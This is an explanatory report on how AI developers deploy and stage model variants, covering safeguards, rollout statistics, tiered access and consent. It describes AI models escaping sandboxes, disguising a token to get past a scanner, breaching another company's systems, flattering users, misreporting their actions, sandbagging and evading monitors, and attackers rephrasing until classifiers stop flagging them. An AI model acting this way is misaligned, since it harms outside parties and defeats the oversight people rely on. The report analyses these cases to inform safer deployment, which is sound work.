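For harms that can't be undone, every variant needs the strictest safeguard that any of them has. In the first table, cutting A's misuse rate for pathogens from 1% to 0.1% would make no difference to an attacker who can use B, whose rate is 3%. Putting a filter that stops 90% of such misuse in front of both variants would cut the highest rate in the set from 3% to 0.3%.

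Filters, like compatible training techniques, protect better when every variant has all of them. Suppose a developer has two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests, independently. An attacker gets through 10% of the time if each variant has one filter, but only 1% of the time if both variants have both. Using both filters also blocks more legitimate requests, so a developer might do this only for harms such as a mass-casualty attack and accept weaker protection against spam.

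A variant known to be riskier shouldn't go to users at random. If 10% of accounts are randomly assigned a weak variant, an attacker with 20 accounts has an 88% chance of reaching it. The developer can reduce that chance to 10% by verifying identities and giving each person the same variant on every account. Verifying identities also helps detect misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes defences that gather evidence from a user's past requests, but notes that attackers may try to evade them by changing accounts.

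An identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. If 100 attackers pass one and the developer then assigns variants at random, about ten get the riskier variant. Access tiers can also require a good reason for using that variant, such as work at a vaccine laboratory. If this second check admits 1% of attackers, one of the 100 gets through on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The riskier variant therefore still needs its own monitoring and limits.

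### When the developer releases the weights

A developer loses all of these controls if it publishes a variant's weights. It can no longer hide which variant an attacker has, limit retries or notice failed attempts. The share of traffic that the variant serves also stops mattering, because every attacker can download a copy.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, emphasise that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw weights it has already released. It also can't restrict who uses them. Someone with the skill to remove the safeguards can publish the altered model for people without that skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma".

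Releasing the most cautious variant of a base model may be little safer than releasing the least cautious one. If A and B differ only in how they learned to refuse, and outsiders can easily undo that training, an attacker who downloads A can soon turn it into the equivalent of B or something worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to include malicious further training. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data gives more durable protection, according to Tse and colleagues, but it doesn't stop the model from using dangerous information that a user supplies.

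Tse and colleagues conclude that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its weights are published than if it runs behind a company's own service. They also suggest widening access gradually before publishing the weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which helped write the framework, did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped the release at any step while the model was still on its own servers.

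A release should arguably be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what attackers can already get. If a published model already gives attackers some help with pathogens, another that gives no more help adds very little risk. The same reasoning applies to variants behind a company's service, and the comparison changes quickly. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put published models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Publishing a model also lets outside researchers inspect the weights and defenders run it on their own computers, and these benefits count against the added risk.

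Marginal risks add up across releases. Suppose developers compare each release with the one before and accept it if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than one percentage point. After ten releases, the chance could be ten points higher, even though each release looked acceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review this cumulative risk. Developers can use a review to stop the next release, but attackers will still have the strongest model already published.

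## Does releasing variants in stages show which one is safer?

A developer can withdraw a variant that runs only on its own servers, so it can give a new variant to a few people, watch what happens, and return to the old one if something goes wrong. But the developer learns only from failures that someone notices, and switching back can't undo harm the new variant has already caused.

### The steps

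A careful staged deployment runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes down what would make it stop, how long each stage will last, and who can order a return to the old variant.
2. Its own staff use the new variant.
3. A small share of users, perhaps 1%, get the new variant while everyone else keeps the old one.
4. If nothing triggers a stop, the developer raises the share and watches again, until all users have the new variant.
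5. If something does, it sends all traffic back to the old variant, which it must have kept available.

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how companies build software around models, describes another option between internal and public use. In a shadow deployment, the new variant answers copies of real requests, but nobody receives the answers. Users aren't exposed to the variant, so the deployment can't show how they would have reacted. The paper cites interviews with engineers who found that "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

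The developer should set the stopping rules before the trial because, after months of work on a variant, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria in advance and basing the trial's size, its length and the authority to reverse the change on how risky the change is. A change in wording might need only a short trial, while a change to how an agent plans its work or uses its memory would need a longer one.

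The practice is older than language models. Software engineers call the small first release a canary release, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites a description of it from 2010. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. Each stage made a larger size public instead of giving the same model to more users, and OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn a size once people had downloaded it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says there is little formal study of how well canary releases work for models whose input data keep changing.

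### How soon a failure appears

Suppose a service handles *V* conversations a day and the new variant gets a share *x* of them. If the variant fails with probability *p* in each conversation, and someone notices each failure with probability *d*, then people notice *V* × *x* × *p* × *d* failures a day on average. The chance of noticing none in *t* days is e^(−*Vxpdt*), which falls to 5% when the exponent reaches −3:

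*t* = 3 / (*V* × *x* × *p* × *d*)

If a developer's models handle 100 million conversations a day, a variant given 1% of them handles 1 million. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about once a day, so the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it within three days if it notices every failure. If it notices only 5% of failures, it needs 60 days for the same chance.

| Share on the new variant | Time for a 95% chance, all failures noticed | Time for a 95% chance, 5% noticed |
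|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 60 days |
| 10% | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 14 hours |

Releasing a variant to a smaller share of users delays the first noticed failure, but doesn't change how many failures happen before it on average. If people notice one failure in 20, an average of 20 failures occur up to and including the first one noticed, whether 1% of users have the variant or all of them do. A small share does reduce the number of failures afterwards, while the developer investigates and withdraws the variant. If that takes five days and the variant fails once a day at a 1% share, another five failures occur, compared with 500 at full release.

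A stage with no observed failures also leaves some risk for the next one. By the rule of three, three clean days at a 1% share put an upper bound of 1 in a million on the failure rate, if the developer notices every failure. At a 10% share, that rate would mean ten failures a day, and any other tenfold expansion after three clean days could also begin with up to ten a day. Doubling the share each time would reduce this limit to two a day, but going from 1% to everyone would take 21 days instead of six. If people notice only 5% of failures, the limits rise to 200 a day for tenfold expansion and 40 for doubling.

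### Telling which variant is safer

Seeing that the new variant can fail doesn't show that the old one is safer. Suppose the old variant, A, fails once in a million conversations and the new one, B, fails twice. A's rate is well known because A still serves 99% of the traffic, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from B's count. With the same significance level and power as in the earlier comparison of two variants, the number of conversations B needs is:

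*n* = 2.8² × 0.000002 / 0.000001² ≈ 16 million

That takes 16 days at a 1% share if the developer notices every failure, and about 310 days if it notices 5% of them. By then the developer may well have replaced both variants.

More time doesn't help if people notice a larger share of one variant's failures than of the other's. Suppose A fails twice in a million conversations and users report 5% of the failures, while B fails four times and users report 2%. The developer receives 0.1 reports per million conversations with A and 0.08 with B, so B looks safer although it fails twice as often. The developer can guard against this by having people or a separate model check a random sample of both variants' conversations, instead of relying on user reports.

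Checking the results every day also makes it more likely that the developer will find a difference that doesn't exist. If two variants are equally safe, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. If the developer repeats the test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore warns against repeatedly inspecting a confidence interval designed for a single look. The developer can correct for this simply by requiring the 0.5% level at each of the ten looks. Some sequential methods also keep the error rate below 5% however often the developer looks. A developer worried about serious harm might apply the stricter standard only to decisions to expand a release, and stop a release on much weaker evidence.

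Both variants also have to run over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that requests may change during a trial. If B's first week coincides with school examinations or an election and is compared with A's figures from the previous month, a change in users could look like a change in the model.

### A fault that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o variants favoured the faulty one. According to OpenAI, the small group of users with the new variant seemed to like it. But OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the new variant, so it was judging the variant partly by a measure it had trained the variant to improve. A model that earns good ratings through flattery will also do well in an A/B test based on ratings.

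OpenAI's expert testers came closer to finding the fault. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company trusted its good test results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as the wrong call.

OpenAI began the general release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous variant. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

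The small trial therefore missed a fault that became obvious within days of full release. Larger trials help detect rare failures, but this one wasn't rare, and OpenAI says the A/B test lacked the right signals. A trial a hundred times larger with the same measures would probably have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good.

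In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Drug trials have the same problem. Manski (2007) notes in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* that trials of heart drugs are often too short to count heart attacks, so researchers measure cholesterol or blood pressure instead. A chatbot rating is a similar substitute, since it records how someone felt about an answer, while the harm from bad personal advice may come weeks later.

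### When a short-term loss is worth it

A developer that minimises expected harm can still have a reason to try a variant that looks worse. Suppose variant A causes 5 harmful conversations per million, while variant B is equally likely to cause 2 or 10. B's average is 6, so A looks safer. If the developer gives B 1% of the traffic for ten days, or 10 million conversations, B will on average cause ten more harmful conversations than A would have.

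The trial will contain about 20 harmful conversations if B is the better variant and about 100 if it is worse, so a developer that notices them all can easily tell which is true. If B is better, moving everyone to it prevents 300 harmful conversations a day, or 30,000 over the next 100 days. B has a 50% chance of being better, so running the trial prevents an average of 15,000 harmful conversations later and adds an average of ten while it runs.

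The benefit depends on how many of the harmful conversations someone notices. If people notice 5% of them, the developer will see an average of one if B is better and five if B is worse. If it switches to B after seeing two or fewer, it will adopt B 92% of the time when B is better and 12% of the time when B is worse, and the average benefit falls to about 10,700. If nobody can notice the harm, the developer will see no harmful conversations from B in either case. A developer that trusts this result will move everyone to B and cause an average of 10,000 more harmful conversations over the 100 days.

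Keeping everyone on A would never reveal whether B is better. Manski's *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* makes this argument about institutions that favour existing policies. The same argument applies to drug approval. If a regulator approves a bad drug, doctors' experience may later expose the mistake, but if it rejects a good one, use of the drug stops and no further evidence appears.

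Manski proposes adaptive diversification, in which the planner uses results from earlier groups of people to decide how to treat later ones. In the x-pox example, exactly one of two treatments works. Suppose the disease arrives in two waves, and the planner gives each treatment to half of the first wave, which Manski treats as a randomised experiment. The planner learns which treatment works from which half survives, then gives it to everyone in the second wave, and they all live. Giving the whole first wave one treatment would also show which one works, but it might kill all of them. With model variants, results from variant A reveal much less about variant B, so some people have to use B to find out how safe it is.

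To choose the shares, Manski recalculates the minimax-regret split for each group. In one of his examples, patients with a life-threatening disease live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years with the existing treatment. Nothing is known about the new treatment, so its average could be anything from zero to five years. Each year, deaths among the first patients narrow that range:

| Years of evidence | Possible average survival with the new treatment | Share of new patients who get it |
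|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 years | 30% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 4.5 years | 28% |
| 2 | 1.8 to 4.4 years | 35% |
| 3 | 2.6 to 4.4 years | 50% |
| 4 | 3.5 to 4.3 years | 98% |
| 5 | 4.3 years | 100% |

After one year, the share falls slightly even though 10% of patients on the new treatment have died, compared with 20% on the old one. The rule is slow because it considers only which outcomes are now impossible and ignores how likely it is that a treatment with a good first year will have a good second one.

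The rule's 30% starting share is also far larger than a typical first stage. Manski's calculation assumes groups so large that chance doesn't affect the results. For common failures, a 1% share of a huge service comes close to that, so a developer doesn't need 30% to learn about them. The reason for the larger share is that it limits the regret of the people treated today, but the delay between a failure and a rollback is a reason against it.

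### Algorithms that move traffic

The developer can adjust the shares continuously instead of waiting for the end of a stage. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to keep trying them to find out which pays best, but loses money while trying the bad ones. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the example of a website choosing among banner ads.

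Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson published in 1933, picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Suppose variant A has had 10 failures in 1,000 conversations and variant B has had 16 in 1,000. The chance that B is safer is about 12%, so B gets 12% of the next conversations. If the same failure rates continue until each variant has served 4,000 conversations, that chance falls to about 1%, and B is rarely used.

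Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that the method's expected total regret after *T* choices between two options is at most of the order of:

ln *T* / Δ + 1 / Δ³

Here Δ is the difference between the options' average results. With a permanent even split, regret grows in proportion to *T*, but ln *T* grows very slowly and is only 50% larger for a billion choices than for a million. The second term is a problem for rare failures. If two variants' failure rates differ by 1 in a million, the bound guarantees nothing, because 1/Δ³ is 10¹⁸, far more than the number of conversations any service will ever have.

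Bandit algorithms also send less traffic to the variant that looks worse, which leaves less evidence for correcting a mistake about it. They aim to get good results during an experiment. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, distinguish this from choosing the best option at the end, for which they propose a different algorithm called exploration sampling. A developer that will soon give everyone the same variant has this second aim.

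A bandit algorithm needs a measure of success that arrives quickly, such as clicks on banner ads. If OpenAI had used one with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, it would probably have moved users towards the sycophantic variant before anyone had made a decision.

### Harm that ends the experiment

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) says that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try every option, on the assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes. This assumption fails if one action can do irreparable damage.

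Suppose there is a 1% chance that B has a flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations. The developer sends 1% of conversations to B for 30 days. If the flaw exists, there is a 95% chance that it causes a catastrophe during the trial. A clean trial is strong evidence of safety because it lowers the probability of the flaw to about 0.05%, but running the trial carries a 0.95% chance of catastrophe. If the developer releases B to everyone after a clean trial, the total risk across both stages is close to the original 1%, so the trial mostly delays any catastrophe rather than preventing it.

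Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, the learner's rate of asking and its regret can both approach zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers a learner with no mentor, which has to be cautious and sometimes decline to act. A developer could use a person as the mentor, letting a new variant handle routine requests but requiring the person's approval for anything irreversible. This works only if the person can recognise a dangerous action.

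A stage can also reveal a catastrophic flaw if the flaw causes smaller failures first. If one in a thousand of a variant's attempts to get round a restriction succeeds, a developer that records the attempts can stop the variant much earlier than one that waits for a success.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI found failures of this smaller kind during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task to speed up the training of a small language model. Users had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point,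 but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its command contained a login token. The model split the token into disguised pieces, reassembled it later, and wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered this sort of behaviour.

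OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

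This is the best case for staged deployment among OpenAI's published accounts, because before the model reached anyone outside, a small group of users found faults that tests had missed. But the account doesn't include the number of sessions the model ran or the proportion of bad actions the monitor caught, so readers can't calculate a bound on the remaining failure rate. The pause also didn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was useful and its release did no harm, but stolen data or a working cyberattack would have been just as hard to recall.

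### Harm before the first public stage

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. That model served no public traffic, so no rule about expanding a release from 1% to 10% of traffic could have prevented the breach.

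The internal stage was in some ways more dangerous than a public one because OpenAI had switched off protections to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company later found that ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. An agent with weak safeguards and a route to the internet can harm people who don't use it, which undermines the assumption behind staged deployment that early stages are the safest because few people are involved.

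Noticing a failure also wasn't enough. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or its significance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. In the detection formula, *d* should therefore be the probability that someone who will stop the model learns of a failure.

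OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate with hindsight, having improved its monitoring while investigating the incident. The evidence about the earlier signs comes mainly from OpenAI. Independent researchers at METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

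OpenAI now has a preset rule for internal work that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A developer that builds several variants needs such a rule even more, because training and testing each one adds opportunities for harm before any user is assigned to it.

### Consent to live testing

People in an early stage take a risk that partly benefits others. In the example with 10 million trial conversations, the users assigned to B faced a higher expected rate of harm so that everyone could later have the better variant. Many of them would still be using the service and so would share in the benefit, but someone harmed during the trial might not.

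Doctors use the term "clinical equipoise" for the uncertainty that justifies a randomised trial, and Manski considers it essentially the same as his own condition for splitting people between treatments. He also argues that his adaptive rule doesn't sacrifice one group for the next, because it chooses each group's split by the regret that group could suffer. He concedes that the rule may not be the best for all the groups together. A developer that believes A is safer and assigns people to B only to gather information can't use this defence. The defence is easier to use if the developer expects B to be better, as it usually does with an update.

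Releasing a variant to everyone at once raises the problem of consent too. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone, it gave no advance notice because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. All of ChatGPT's users received a less tested variant without being asked, which seems harder to justify than giving it to 1% of them. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

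It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in some cases, for users who want to try a model before release. Volunteers give the clearest consent, but they may differ from other users. Manski makes the same criticism of drug trials, which show how a treatment works only among people who agreed to take part. Someone in a mental health crisis is probably less likely to join an alpha test than a programmer who enjoys new software, so the test could find no problems and still miss the users most at risk from sycophancy. A developer could begin with volunteers and then assign the variant to a random share of all users, who would be told about it and could switch back. But knowing which variant they have may influence users' ratings and help attackers find the weaker one.

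Users can't consent on behalf of other people who might be harmed. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The caps on severe failures that Abbas and colleagues propose would rule out some trials, however valuable the information from them. Tests before release can rarely prove that a variant will stay under a very low cap, so the developer has to restrict what the variant can do in the first stages of release, for example by cutting off its internet access or requiring a person to approve anything irreversible.

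## How do AI developers divide users among variants now?

As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their models' riskiest abilities for customers they have vetted, and give everyone else the same or similar models with stricter safeguards. This gives much less protection against undiscovered faults than against known risks, because vetted and ordinary users often share one set of weights.

### One model under two names

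In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is open to all customers. Separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests it receives for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model).

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, to the cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a project on which it works with the US government. It also planned a programme for a few biology researchers, whose version would keep the cyber safeguards but not those on biology and chemistry. Lifting safeguards one subject at a time limits the damage from a mistake in vetting. If an attacker got into the biology programme, the cyber classifiers would still apply.

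Later versions kept the arrangement but changed who could use them. TechSpot reported that Mythos 5.1 was for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations, and tbreak reported that only some US organisations could use it at launch. For version 5.2, released on November 9, organisations can apply through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They can use it only inside Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and tracks repairs, so Anthropic limits what they can do with the model instead of checking who they are.

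Dividing users among these tiers does not diversify faults in the model itself. If training gave the shared model a hidden aim, Fable and Mythos both have it, so the probability that all traffic is faulty is the same as with a single deployment. The tiers could make such a fault more dangerous, because the version with the fewest restrictions is used on critical software. Vetting Mythos customers makes misuse less likely but does not change the model's aims.

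The two versions can also become unavailable together. tbreak reports that Anthropic disabled both worldwide in June after a US government order and restored Fable 5 on July 1. A customer who wanted a backup therefore needed a different model.

### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers above ordinary service. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. When the tiers began in August, leading models were refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

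At the end of November, the help page from OpenAI listed these levels of access:

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Mostly standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
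| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

"Mostly" covers an exception in the second row: Blue users also get fewer refusals if their organisation has approval for Red.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration of an attack). OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Blue (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). By the end of November, it had extended them only to Blue users in organisations approved for Red. OpenAI removed this exception with GPT-6.2.

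Businesses, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is for approved businesses, and individuals can't normally get it. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval. An approved user still gets standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user turns it on for a request. Organisations may use Daybreak only internally and only on systems they own or have permission to test.

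OpenAI also places tighter limits on accounts that it considers higher risk. Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from these accounts than from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that OpenAI trained this adjustable boundary into the model. One set of weights can therefore have at least three risk profiles for misuse, depending on the account. Someone who opens a new account may get the ordinary boundary until OpenAI has a reason to change it.

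The Cyber models differ in more than their safeguards. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, so it could have faults that Sol lacks. A company may also train different values into its general and specialised models. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, has noted that Claude's constitution covers only the company's mainline production models. A specialised variant could therefore have different values without violating the constitution, and evidence that a mainline model follows the constitution might not apply to the variant.

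### When another model answers

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.2 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

Individual users can differ widely from the average. Anthropic initially had Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist might get Opus 4.8 for much of the day while a novelist never did. The fallback therefore sorts people by the subjects they ask about, even though everyone has the same subscription.

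Most people who trigger a fallback probably mean no harm. Suppose that 100 of every million sessions involve an attacker, and that the classifiers catch 95 of those. If 5% of all sessions trigger a fallback, then 99.8% of those 50,000 sessions involve no attacker. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and argues that an answer from Opus is much better for these users than a refusal.

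By November, Anthropic had recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, as Help Net Security reports. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, and cybersecurity had a share *w* of them under Fable 5.1, then:

0.6*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.55

*w* = 0.75

Judging from rounded figures, roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, nearly all the blocks it removed had been stopping harmless requests.

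How much protection a fallback gives depends on the second model as well as the classifiers. Let *c* be the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers catch, *m*_F the share that Fable would help with if nothing stopped it, and *m*_O the share that Opus would help with. The share of dangerous requests that get help is then:

(1 − *c*) × *m*_F + *c* × *m*_O

Suppose that *c* is 95%, *m*_F is 40% and *m*_O is 5%. Fable then helps with 2% of attackers' requests and Opus with 4.75%, a total of 6.75%. Improving the classifiers to 99% lowers the total only to 5.35%, and even with perfect classifiers, Opus would still help with 5%. Refusing flagged requests outright, with *c* still at 95%, would leave only Fable's 2%. The comparison overstates the danger from Opus, because help from a weaker model is usually less useful to an attacker.

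Anthropic's published cyber tests measured only the Fable term. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and the model made no progress on the tasks. The tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. A separate public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on a wide range of requests) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing.

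Telling users about a fallback helps them judge the answer, but it also shows an attacker that the classifiers flagged the request. The attacker can then rephrase it until the notice stops appearing. In a similar test by Anthropic, an automated attacker could restart or go back whenever Fable blocked it, for up to 400 turns. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, and Anthropic hadn't yet seen this kind of attack succeed on complex, realistic tasks in the system that customers use. Anthropic also stores all traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

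Fallbacks also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. OpenAI has pointed out that Claude Fable 5.2's results on the professional-work test Agents' Last Exam exclude nine tasks that triggered a switch to a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The results therefore cover only Fable's work, while a customer doing the same tasks would get some work from another model.

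When OpenAI's monitor detects suspected misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, it can stop the task rather than pass it to a second model. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action before Astra continues. For developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task ends. Stopping the task avoids any risk from a second model, but can completely interrupt legitimate work.

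### Which version the tests describe

A company that offers one model under several sets of safeguards has to decide which version to test. Anthropic ran its alignment assessment on Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and inferred that Fable 5 would show a similar level. This inference is reasonable for behaviour that comes from the shared weights, but the assessment provides little evidence about misuse, because the two versions have different safeguards.

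OpenAI's evidence on Astra also combines several versions. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI feared that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used program that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, but the published results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not its default form, so they are evidence of the model's abilities but overstate what an ordinary user can obtain.

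OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra let through about a fifth as many as Sol. OpenAI also set traps in simulated hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that others will install. Which of the two models appears best therefore depends on which tests the developer gives more weight.

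Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI found it better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to do badly on tests without being caught. These findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, but they still make it harder to rule out a hidden aim. Astra could therefore have a lower estimated rate of bad behaviour than Sol, but with more uncertainty around the estimate.

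Anthropic's figures show how much successive variants can differ. It gave several models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files placed outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
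| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them. If each model faced 1,800 independent scenarios, the difference between two rates near 3% would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, three times the gap. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 recognising the test could explain part of it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

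Outside testers may also examine a different variant from the one customers get. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the research organisation METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. The test is a cautious check for dangerous abilities, since the released model should be less capable. It is weaker evidence about honesty or obedience, because later training could have made either worse.

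### Holding a variant back

A developer can also decline to release a variant. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately. It behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

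The new model was better in at least one way, because it gave up on tasks less often. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Such a bar resembles the caps on severe failures that Abbas and colleagues propose.

OpenAI could have given GPT-6.1 Astra to 1% of users and monitored the results, but the trial would have been less informative because users notice fewer of a model's failures when it misreports its own actions. OpenAI could also keep offering GPT-6 Astra, so withholding the new variant denied customers an improvement but did not leave them without a service.

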